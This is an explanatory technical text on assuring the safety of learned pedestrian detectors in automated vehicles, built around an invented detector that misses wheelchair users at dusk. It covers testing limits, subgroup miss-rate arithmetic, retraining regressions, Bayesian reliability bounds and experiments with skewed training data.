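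These figures are the researchers' judgements about an old edition of one standard, and they measure lost methods rather than undetected faults. Skipping a check on variable names does no harm in a trained model, which has no variable names to confuse. The loss of walk-throughs and inspections matters much more. Some of the substitutes suggested in the 2018 report have also been slow to mature. The report cited early work on mathematically proving properties of networks, but in 2025 the National Academies still judged such methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models.

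Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. ISO 26262 lists three versions: the share of statements executed, the share of branches taken, and a stricter measure (MC/DC) that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the braking rule, four tests achieve full coverage on all three: a near object at 5, 50 and 90 km/h, and a distant object at 50 km/h. The faulty rule passes all four because none uses a speed between 60 and 80 km/h. Even in ordinary software, full coverage does not imply correct code, but incomplete coverage shows engineers which lines no test has run.

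In conventional software, engineers can find gaps in their tests by looking for code that the tests never run. This doesn't work for a typical image network, because every picture passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one photograph of an empty road executes practically all of the program. Salay and Czarnecki mention measures designed for networks, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. Engineers cannot tell from a high share which scenes are missing from the data.

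Engineers can review the dataset instead, and Salay and Czarnecki would require them to verify it against written data requirements. A reviewer who searches the image tags for "wheelchair" and "dusk" will find the gap within minutes, but only if someone has recorded posture and light for every image and thought to check the two together.

### Repair by patch and repair by retraining

To repair the braking rule, the programmer changes 60 to 80, tests the rule at speeds in between, and reruns the existing tests. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues warn in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020) that fixing any error in such a vehicle can disturb functions that engineers have already proven, and that the vehicle may need some form of recertification. But engineers can trace which parts of the program use the rule's result, and they divide critical systems into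 regions that limit how far a fault can spread.

Repairing the detector takes longer. The National Academies describe an "outer loop" for situations a system first encounters in service. Developers collect training data for the new situation and separate data for verification, retrain the perception component, and adapt the planner so that the vehicle responds properly to what it can now recognize. Retraining the detector for dusk can also change how it performs at noon.

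Specialists call an input that the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong a *negative flip*. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) places such flips typically near the boundaries between classes, and studies them in models that developers extend with new classes, as the carmaker might do by adding "wheelchair user". Average accuracy can conceal them:

new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips

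with both kinds of flip expressed as shares of all inputs. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example in which two updates produce the same overall change, although one spoils 1 prediction in 10 and the other 3 in 10. The paper concerns malicious phone apps, but the arithmetic is the same for pedestrians. A carmaker that looks only at the average could release an update that finds wheelchair users at dusk and has begun to miss some children at noon.

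Nakagawa and colleagues, most of them at Fujitsu, tested whether engineers can avoid this. They note that retraining needs suitable new data and does not always correct the intended defect. Their customers often expect repairs to work as they do in conventional software. The team therefore left the training data unchanged and used its tool to adjust only the suspect weights. An automated search tried many combinations of new values and scored each by how many failures it repaired, with a deduction for every correct result it broke.

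The network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes, and the team had 10,186 images for training, repair and testing. It tried 66 settings of the tool, with ten runs each. When the targets were partly hidden cars, overall accuracy did not fall, but the network misclassified some images of such cars that it had previously classified correctly. When the targets were front and rear views, the team found a setting that caused no new errors on test images in the target group, but it improved accuracy only slightly. The gain was even smaller when that group had been rare in training and became common later, which is the situation closest to a gap in the data.

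The tool made fewer repairs as the team set stricter limits on new failures, and about one or none when the team allowed no new failures in either the training or the test images. Nakagawa and colleagues add that avoiding new failures on unseen images is inherently difficult. The scoring also gave every repaired image the same value, so the search favoured easy cases and those with many similar images. Rare cases, such as a wheelchair user at dusk, would tend to come last.

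This was one small study of one network, and it adjusted weights rather than retraining with better data. It does support a cautious rule that after either kind of repair, engineers need to repeat the old tests, checking the results for each image as well as the average, and add new tests for the repaired situation. Salay and colleagues expect that engineers will also find it hard to reuse parts of the previous safety assessment.

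### When the written requirement has the gap

The comparison so far is too favourable to conventional software, because a typing mistake is the kind of fault its methods catch best. Engineers must identify assumptions about the environment before they can write requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider these assumptions "often the most difficult and fault-prone aspects" of the work. They add that in many of the worst recent failures, either components met their requirements, which may have been faulty, or a fault in one component set off a wider failure. Their examples include the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS. They give no counts, so "often" is their judgement as experienced specialists.

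The braking rule can illustrate their point. Suppose the programmer implemented the requirement exactly as written, but it only covered speeds up to 60 km/h because nobody had considered crossings on fast country roads. This fault resembles the missing dusk images much more closely.

| | Typing mistake in the code | Speeds missing from the requirement | Dusk scenes missing from the training data |
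|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the component against its specification | Reveals the fault | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing |
| Trigger | Above 60 and up to 80 km/h | Any speed above 60 km/h | No exact limits |
| What a reviewer has to read | One line of code | One sentence | Thousands of images and their tags |
| Repair | One number | One sentence and one number | New images, retraining and a full set of tests |

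As the first row shows, conventional and learned components can both have incomplete specifications, which had seemed to be the clearest difference between them. People can forget a situation in a specification document as easily as in a plan for recording training data, and in both cases the component passes the check. Because conventional projects often have this fault too, it does not make learned components uniquely dangerous.

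The other differences in the table still hold. A reader who sees "60 km/h" in a requirement can ask why it stops there, but a set of photographs contains no statement that they were all taken before sunset. A carmaker can reduce this difference by writing requirements for its data. It has much less influence over the unclear boundary of the conditions that trigger a fault and the unpredictable effects of retraining, because these come from the way the network works. Bloomfield and Rushby regard learned components as unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures, which add to any faults in the system's requirements.

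Salay and Czarnecki conclude that developers should use machine learning for a safety requirement only if they cannot acceptably meet it with a hand-written program. They consider "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" impossible to specify completely, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precise enough to program, using radar or laser sensors. The second requirement may be enough for braking, since a car that stops for any obstacle does not need to recognize a wheelchair user. The car would need to recognize one if it could not avoid a collision and had to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

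## What probability theory says about missing and rare situations

A gap in training data does harm only when the missing situation comes up, so its effect depends on how common the situation is as well as on how badly the detector copes with it. Suppose engineers divide all of a car's encounters with pedestrians into subgroups that do not overlap and leave nobody out. The detector's overall miss rate in operation is then

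R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₘrₘ

Here q₁ is the share of encounters in the first subgroup, r₁ is the detector's miss rate in that subgroup, and m is the number of subgroups.

In the invented carmaker's case, let wheelchair users at dusk make up 1 in 10,000 encounters, and let the detector miss half of them. It misses 0.1 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is

R = 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00105

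or about 0.105 percent. The detector is 500 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user at dusk as anyone else, yet the subgroup raises the average by only a twentieth. Engineers who looked only at the average would need a random test of roughly 1.5 million encounters before so small a difference stood out from chance.

### Test data with a different mix

A test set has its own shares, t₁ to tₘ, and it misstates the operational rate by

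(t₁ − q₁)r₁ + … + (tₘ − qₘ)rₘ

The differences in brackets add up to zero, so the wrong mix of subgroups would not distort the measured miss rate if the detector had the same miss rate in every subgroup. The test gives a misleading rate when it contains too many or too few of the people the detector is unusually likely to miss.

The measured rate can be too low or too high. The carmaker's test set comes from office-hours drives and contains no wheelchair users at dusk, so it gives 0.1 percent, which is too low. If a safety team made such cases a tenth of the test set, it would measure 5.1 percent, almost fifty times the operational rate. The second set is much better at exposing the fault, but its average is not a valid forecast of the operational rate.

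Larger subgroups can distort the average more. Suppose, in a separate example, that 30 percent of encounters on the road happen after sunset, but only 5 percent of those in the test set do. If the detector misses 1 percent of people after sunset and 0.1 percent by day, its overall miss rate is 0.145 percent in the test and 0.37 percent on the road.

### What reweighting can repair

If engineers know both sets of shares, they can correct this bias by multiplying each test result by the ratio q/t for its subgroup. Encounters after sunset get a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and daytime encounters get 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The weighted average is 0.37 percent, as it should be, because the test shares cancel:

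t × (q/t) × r = q × r

The same weights can go into the training loss, so that each subgroup influences the average as much as it would in a dataset with the right mix.

Reweighting assumes that the images within each subgroup resemble those in operation and have correct labels. If all the evening images show one well-lit street, a weight of 6 gives that street six times the influence. Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because a few images determine much of it. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 test images with 50 from after sunset give a reweighted result about as precise as one from 430 images in the right proportions.

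Reweighting cannot correct for a subgroup that is missing entirely. If the dataset contains no wheelchair users at dusk, t is zero and the ratio is 0.0001/0, which is undefined. The weighted sum includes only subgroups that are present, so it has no term for wheelchair users at dusk, whatever weights the engineers give the rest. Merging this subgroup with everyone else at dusk would avoid the division by zero, but it would assume that the detector handles seated and walking people equally well at dusk, which is in doubt.

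Even where reweighting works, engineers may not want it for training. Suppose the carmaker has deliberately collected 5,000 images of wheelchair users at dusk for a training set of 100,000. Weights that restored the operational proportions would reduce the influence of those images to that of 10. The engineers would do better to train on the enriched set and use the weights only to estimate the miss rate on the road.

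### How many cases a test needs

A random sample of 20,000 encounters contains two wheelchair users at dusk on average. The probability that it contains none is

(1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

or 13.5 percent. Since the detector finds half of these people, the probability that the test records no miss in this subgroup is higher still, at about 37 percent.

Exposing the fault is easy once somebody looks for it. Given ten wheelchair users at dusk, the detector would miss at least one with a probability of 99.9 percent. It takes many more cases to show that a repair has worked. Suppose the carmaker wants 95 percent confidence that the retrained detector misses fewer than 1 percent of wheelchair users at dusk. In classical statistics, this means that a detector with a miss rate of 1 percent would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test:

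0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299, so the detector has to find 299 people without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases.

A team driving at random would need about 3 million encounters to record 299 wheelchair users at dusk. A team that sets out to record them needs only the 299, provided that these are separate encounters with a realistic variety of chairs, streets and light. Several hundred consecutive frames of one volunteer would count as little more than one case. The team would also have to repeat this for every other subgroup with its own requirement, which is possible only for subgroups that someone has listed.

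### Types that nobody has seen

Engineers cannot go out and record a type of encounter that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how often such types will turn up. The usual method, the Good-Turing estimate, bears the names of Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. It needs only the number of encounters in a sample, N, and the number of types that appear in it exactly once, N₁:

probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ N₁/N

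For example, reviewers might sort 2,000 random encounters by posture, walking aid and light, and find 60 types. If 14 of these types, such as a person on crutches in fog, appear only once, the estimated share of encounters belonging to types missing from the sample is 14/2,000, or 0.7 percent. That would be about 700 of the next 100,000 encounters.

This works because each encounter in the sample can be treated as if it came next, after the other 1,999. Its type would be new only if it appeared once in the sample, which is true of 14 encounters, or 0.7 percent. The next encounter has about the same chance of being a new type.

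The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent random draws from the conditions in which the cars will drive. Training sets seldom meet this assumption, because developers choose where and when to record and often add extra difficult cases. Counting each video frame as an encounter would wrongly make the estimate zero, because every person appears in dozens of frames and so no type would appear exactly once.

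The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort. If they start sorting by jacket colour too, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, although the street has not changed. The method gives only the combined share of all unseen types. It does not identify them or indicate whether the detector would miss them.

### From miss rates to an acceptance decision

The acceptance criterion that Burton proposes, a minimum probability AC that the system fulfils its guarantee, is closely related to the subgroup formula. He gives each input i a probability P(i) of occurring in the operational design domain. In words, his condition is:

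(total P(i) of inputs that satisfy A and for which G holds) / (total P(i) of inputs that satisfy A) ≥ AC

A stands for the assumptions about operating conditions and G for the guarantee. If the guarantee is that the detector finds the pedestrian, the left side equals 1 − R. The invented detector scores 99.895 percent and fails a criterion of 99.9 percent, but it scores 99.9 percent on the office-hours test set and passes.

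Inputs that violate A count toward neither total, so the carmaker could also meet the criterion by excluding dusk from the operating conditions, provided the function stays off then.

According to Burton, engineers can never characterize the distribution P(i) perfectly for a system as complex as autonomous driving, so any failure rate they calculate is an approximation. In practice they use a measured failure rate, the number of failed test inputs divided by the number of test inputs that satisfy A. This counts every test input equally, as if all were equally likely on the road. Burton therefore wants test inputs to reflect the expected distribution, but he also wants them to be able to reveal failures, and recommends edge cases for this. One set of inputs can hardly do both unless engineers know how often each kind of input occurs well enough to reweight the results.

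Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tried to calculate such a rate for image classifiers and other learned classifiers. Their method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimates the probability that the next input in operation will fall into each cell. They call this distribution the "operational profile". They then test the classifier on random inputs from each cell to estimate its failure rate there. The overall estimate is the sum of each cell's probability multiplied by its failure rate. Their main example uses 62,500 cells for inputs that are points in a square. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for images they compress the data to a few features and then test only a sample of cells.

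Gaps in the data cause two problems for this method. First, it assumes that the collected data follows the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that this may not hold, because developers normally balance training data so that the model performs well on every category. Second, when a cell contains no data, the method determines the right answer by a vote among the model's own predictions, assuming that the model beats random guessing everywhere. If a detector missed nearly every wheelchair user at dusk, its mistake would be counted as the right answer, and the method would record almost no failures there.

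In the main published example, the method estimated a failure rate of 0.49 percent, but the model got 1.8 percent of the test data wrong. On a dataset with sparser training points, the figures were 0.83 and 8.0 percent. The voting in empty cells may explain part of the difference, although the test data may also have differed from the estimated profile. Either way, the estimate is not a safe upper limit on the failure rate where data is sparse.

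### The limits of proof by testing

Testing for a miss rate of 1 percent takes only 299 cases because that rate is high. Aviation engineers require much lower failure rates, and in 1993 two papers independently showed that testing cannot confirm them.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat each input to a program as an independent trial with a constant failure probability p. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then

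1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A program might be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see that failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing can be much faster for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years. Software that processes images from a car's camera wouldn't get this speedup, because the camera supplies many images every second.

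Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless consider it reasonable to require no more than one failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

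Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that remain take ever longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. The same pattern is likely if a carmaker fills gaps in its training data whenever a customer's car fails to detect someone. The carmaker would fill the common gaps first, and average performance would soon look good while many rare gaps remained.

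Another possibility is to run several components side by side, so that one catches what another misses. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions, the system's hourly failure probability is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 percent if they don't. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independent versions would produce.

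Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. The wheelchair example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a second detector has the same miss rates as the first, and that within each subgroup the two fail independently. Multiplying the overall rates would suggest that both miss the same person in about 1.1 out of a million encounters. The correct calculation goes subgroup by subgroup:

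0.0001 × 0.5² + 0.9999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000026

That is 26 in a million, about 24 times the first figure. Wheelchair users at dusk make up 5 percent of the people a single detector misses, but 96 percent of the people both detectors miss. A second detector therefore helps nearly everyone except the group that most needs it, unless its training data covers that group.

In a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. They said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and that they had not set a fixed numerical limit, although some readers had assumed so. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging each output could be trusted. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would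 also have to check whether simulated dusk looks enough like real dusk.

### Adding confidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's analysis implies that anyone who wants a strong conclusion from a feasible test has to start with strong beliefs. People may choose those beliefs because they are convenient. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit this danger by having assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and assume the worst about everything else.

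*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to fatal accidents. It assumes that the probability of a fatal accident is the same in every mile, that miles are independent, and that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change during the test. The assessors state their confidence θ that the vehicle already meets an engineering goal ε, and a lowest rate that current technology could achieve. Of the many prior distributions that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the true rate is no higher than p.

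If the vehicle drives n miles without a fatal accident, the worst case is easy to describe. With probability θ the vehicle only just meets its goal, and otherwise its rate is barely above p, where a long run without accidents does least to rule it out. The confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p to the fatality rate of American human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and set a goal of a rate 100 times lower. The table shows how far a vehicle must drive without a fatality to support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The first row uses the classical calculation from a widely cited RAND Corporation study.

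| Approach | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---:|
| Classical statistics, no prior confidence | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90 percent confident beforehand that the goal is met | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10 percent confident beforehand | 476 million |

The amount of driving required depends heavily on prior confidence, and it falls to zero when θ is 95 percent. But no amount of driving will support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessors have stated no belief about lower rates.

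The method therefore depends on how well θ is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a relatively simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is sensible for a radar that stops the car for any obstacle. But if the subsystem takes its list of objects from the camera detector, it will miss any object the detector misses, and 90 percent confidence would be hard to defend.

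### Failures without a description

Road-test records often count failures without describing them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that using such records can give dangerously optimistic results, even when the method assumes the worst about everything unknown.

They consider a run-time monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. As long as it has not failed, the record's lack of detail makes no difference. They then suppose that the monitor fails once, after enough correct decisions to give assessors 95 percent confidence, and calculate how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence.

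How many correct decisions a monitor must make after a failure to regain the assessors' confidence depends on whether they know which kind of failure occurred and on what they believed beforehand. If they could not rule out that a good monitor practically never misses a danger, a single missed danger counts so heavily against the monitor that, in the worst case, no number of later correct decisions restores their confidence. If they had evidence that even good monitors have some minimum rate of each kind of failure, recovery is possible but slow. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the monitor would need about 10 trillion more correct decisions. An analysis that uses only the fact that a failure occurred, and not which kind, gives a figure roughly 1,000 times smaller.

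These numbers come from worst-case beliefs and illustrative targets, so they do not measure how wrong a real assessment would be. Salako and Muhammad propose that assessors who do not know which failures were false alarms and which were missed dangers calculate the result for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence. The paper does not analyse records that leave out the subgroup, such as whether a missed pedestrian was in a wheelchair. But it cites an earlier comparison by Popov, in which a conservative analysis that ignored a vehicle's different operating modes was sometimes less cautious than one that included them. That is a good reason to record light, posture and road type with every failure.

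Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption of independence by letting the outcome of each decision depend on the previous one and giving the assessors some doubt about independence. The worst-case confidence at first rose with each success but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean that the monitor is good, or that it has been working in easy conditions that persist. A car that drives only in daylight for months could produce such a run.

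### When the environment changes

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict from the results how reliable it would be in another. If the carmaker begins selling in a town with a large rehabilitation hospital, where wheelchair users at dusk make up 1 in 100 encounters, the subgroup formula shows that the overall miss rate rises from 0.105 percent to about 0.6 percent, although the detector is the same. Engineers can calculate this increase before the first sale there if they have measured the miss rate for each subgroup, but not if they know only the average.

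Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, say that a constant failure rate no longer applies after changes such as a move to another country or the thorough retraining of a component. They extend conservative Bayesian inference with beliefs about how the old and new rates are related, for instance that the new environment is less demanding. Miles driven before the change then still provide some evidence, but someone has to justify that belief. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment.

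Different changes invalidate different results:

| Result | Same situations in new proportions | New kind of situation | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | Fails, but engineers can recalculate it from subgroup rates | Fails | Fails |
| Miss rate in a tested subgroup | Holds if conditions within the subgroup stay the same | Holds for that subgroup only | Fails |
| Weights for correcting proportions | Need new frequencies | Undefined for the new kind | Hold for the same dataset |
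| Good-Turing estimate | Fails | Fails | Holds, since it describes the road and not the detector |
| Conservative Bayesian bound | Fails without further beliefs | Fails without further beliefs | Fails without further beliefs |

A carmaker may not notice such a change, because the proportions of different situations can shift while the cars stay in the same town. In much of Europe, dusk comes after the evening rush hour in June and during or before it in December, so a test that ends in September will underestimate how many people cross the road in poor light. A learned planning component can also change the proportions itself, since one bad steering decision may take the car into positions missing from its training data, where further mistakes are more likely.

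## Experiments that remove or distort training data

The subgroup formula needs a miss rate for every subgroup, and the rates given so far for wheelchair users at dusk are invented. Researchers can measure the effect of a data defect by creating one on purpose. They remove or relabel part of a dataset, train one model on the damaged version and another on the original, and compare the two models.

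Comparing a single pair of models is not enough, because training is partly random. The algorithm usually starts from random parameters and goes through the images in random order, so even two models trained on the same data differ. If the model trained on the damaged data does worse, the difference could be due to chance.

### Planting a fault and retraining

Software testers have long planted faults to find out how good their tests are. In mutation testing, they make a small change to a program, such as replacing 80 with 60 in the braking rule, and run their tests on the altered program, the "mutant". Tests that notice the change "kill" the mutant. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, present a tool that does this for deep learning, with 24 kinds of change drawn from catalogues of real faults. Three of them correspond closely to the complaints developers make about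 training data:

- *Removing* deletes a chosen percentage of the examples, in the same proportion from every class.
- *Unbalancing* deletes examples only from classes that are already rarer than average.
- *Mislabelling* gives a chosen percentage of one class, by default the most common, a different label.

The tool trains the original model 20 times and the mutant 20 times. It counts the mutant as killed if the two sets of scores differ significantly at the 5 percent level and the difference is large enough relative to the variation between runs:

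|mean score of originals − mean score of mutants| / standard deviation between runs ≥ 0.5

Humbatova and colleagues applied the tool to five systems, which took 13,400 training runs. For each kind of damage to the data, they searched for the smallest amount that the comparison could still detect. The table shows the share of all possible amounts that the comparison detected.

| System | Removing | Unbalancing | Mislabelling |
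|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Recognizing speakers | 94% | 0% | 97% |
| Predicting film ratings | 94% | 38% | 94% |
| Estimating gaze from pictures of eyes | 75% | 1% | 88% |
| Steering a simulated car | 87% | 0% | 81% |

For the digits, 97 percent means that the comparison detected the damage once about 3 percent of the training images had been removed. The steering model was less sensitive to wrong labels, and the smallest detectable share was about 19 percent of the chosen class.

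These shares probably overstate how much the damage would matter in use. The team scored the models on the complete original training set, including the examples it had deleted for the mutants. The undamaged models had already seen those examples, so part of their lead may come from memorization. On separate test images for the steering model, the comparison caught 77 percent of the range of changes that it caught on the training data. On a weakened test set, without the images most sensitive to changes in the model, it caught none. These two figures also cover faults planted in the training program, but they suggest that poorly chosen test images can completely hide a known fault.

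The damage can also affect very few inputs. Unbalancing the digits in the training data turned a right answer into a wrong one for less than 1 percent of images on average.

### Leaving out a kind of situation

DeepCrime's removal operator takes the same share from every class, so it makes a dataset smaller without creating an omission. The unbalancing operator comes closer to creating one, since its strongest setting deletes the rarer classes altogether. For the steering model, the tool sorts the angles into three bands, one around the average position and one on either side, so the rarer bands are presumably the sharper left and right turns. The table's zero for this operator on the steering model means that the comparison found no significant difference even at the strongest setting.

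This result does not establish that a car can learn to steer without seeing bends, because the score was an average over all images and sharp turns made up a small part of them. A test on the sharp turns alone might have given a different answer. The team also later judged the results for four kinds of change to this system too noisy to decide reliably whether the mutant was killed.

In a cleaner experiment, the invented carmaker would train one group of detectors on all its recordings and a second group on the same recordings with every dusk image replaced by a daytime one. Replacing the images keeps the datasets the same size, so the engineers don't confuse the effect of having less data with the effect of having no dusk images. They would then test both groups separately on dusk, daytime and night scenes. To study the wheelchair gap, they would remove only wheelchair users at dusk, keeping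 walkers at dusk and wheelchair users by day. The difference between the groups would show how much of what the detector learned from other situations carries over to this one. The engineers would need to test the effect of removing rain, or one class of object such as cyclists, in the same way.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides a partial example from medical imaging, a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten copies of the network on photographs from four types of camera and tested them on photographs from a fifth. The copies differed only in some of their random starting values. Their accuracy varied more on the 287 images from the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test images, and a difference that large would arise by chance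 less than 1 percent of the time. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were similarly trustworthy for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in trustworthiness for the fifth.

The experiment included no comparison model trained with the fifth camera, so it does not measure how much the gap reduced accuracy. It does indicate that the gap made the copies less predictable. A hospital that tested one copy on the unfamiliar camera could not assume that the result would hold for another copy.

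Sometimes a model copes surprisingly well without a whole type of recording. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared pedestrian detectors trained on BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes, with one trained on MS COCO, a general collection that covers 80 kinds of object. They scored them on driving scenes by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding people without raising false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps sufficiently with the annotator's box:

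overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

When the required overlap was 50 percent, the detector trained on general photographs scored 56.9 and those trained on driving scenes averaged 45.4. At 75 percent, the general detector scored 16.0 and the others averaged 18.8. The general detector was apparently better at finding people but worse at outlining them the way the driving dataset does. BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in MS COCO, the general detector's training set, generally do not. The amount of training may also have differed. The detectors trained on driving scenes went through 3,350 steps of eight images each, which is less than half of one pass through the 70,000 images available. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of leaving driving scenes out of the training data.

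### Getting the proportions wrong

A model can learn a shortcut when its training data includes every kind of situation but in skewed proportions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appeared on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land; only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. A model could therefore classify most training images correctly from the background alone. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

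The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, in the ordinary way. On new images, it reached 97.3 percent accuracy on average, with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group, waterbirds on land. It had classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 rare ones, but had not learned enough from those 56 to recognize new waterbirds on land reliably.

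This makes the problem harder to repair. Sagawa and colleagues tried a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

L_worst(θ) = max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ))

Here L₁ to L₄ are the average losses for the four combinations of bird and background. If the network fits every training image perfectly, all four losses are close to zero, so the new formula has almost nothing left to improve. The researchers therefore combined it with limits on training that prevent a perfect fit. They also tried drawing images from all four groups equally often.

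| Training method, same images throughout | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary training, stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary training, best settings | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal draws from each group, best settings | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO, best settings | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Sampling equally from each group worked well here, but on a language task in the same paper it did slightly worse than ordinary training, with worst-group accuracy of 64.8 percent compared with 66.4 percent. Engineers who reweight training data evidently need to check the result.

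Wilson and colleagues studied an imbalance that already existed in a dataset. They had annotators sort the larger pedestrians in BDD100K by skin tone and found 2,724 with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin in the training set. They then tested eight detectors, all trained on MS COCO, on BDD100K's validation images. When a predicted box had to overlap the true box by at least 75 percent, the detectors' average scores were 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At 50 percent, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4, so the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

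The researchers then intervened in the training. They trained their own detectors on BDD100K and gave darker-skinned pedestrians more weight in part of the loss, with ten training runs for each weight. These are the scores at 75 percent overlap:

| Weight on darker-skinned pedestrians | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
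| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Scores rose for both groups, but the gap between them barely narrowed. If the smaller group's low weight in training had been the main reason for the gap, tripling that weight should have narrowed it more. The study does not show whether collecting more pictures of darker-skinned people would have worked better.

### Is the data the cause?

An imbalance in the data may not be the cause of a gap in performance that accompanies it. Darker-skinned pedestrians might, for instance, have appeared more often in crowds or at night. Wilson and colleagues checked both explanations. When they removed people who were partly hidden, the gap at 75 percent overlap grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. In daytime images alone, their own detectors still scored 63.9 for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 58.4 for darker-skinned ones. The order reversed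 at night, but the night-time sample contained only 15 darker-skinned people.

The larger problem is that the gap may not exist. The validation set had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and the researchers calculated that a score based on that number could be off by 17 points. They estimated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. In an appendix, they scored the eight MS COCO detectors on the larger BDD100K training set, which the detectors had never seen. The gap disappeared, with average scores of 62.0 and 62.2. When they left out partly hidden people, a gap of 3.5 points returned. Occlusion therefore mattered more than the first check suggested, and the 11-point gap is best treated as an early warning from a small sample.

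Waterbirds gives clearer evidence that failures depend on more than the training data. Every row of the table used the same images, but accuracy in the worst group ranged from 6.7 to 91.4 percent depending on how the researchers trained the network. An engineer could reasonably blame the skewed backgrounds or the training method, since changing the method removed most of the failures.

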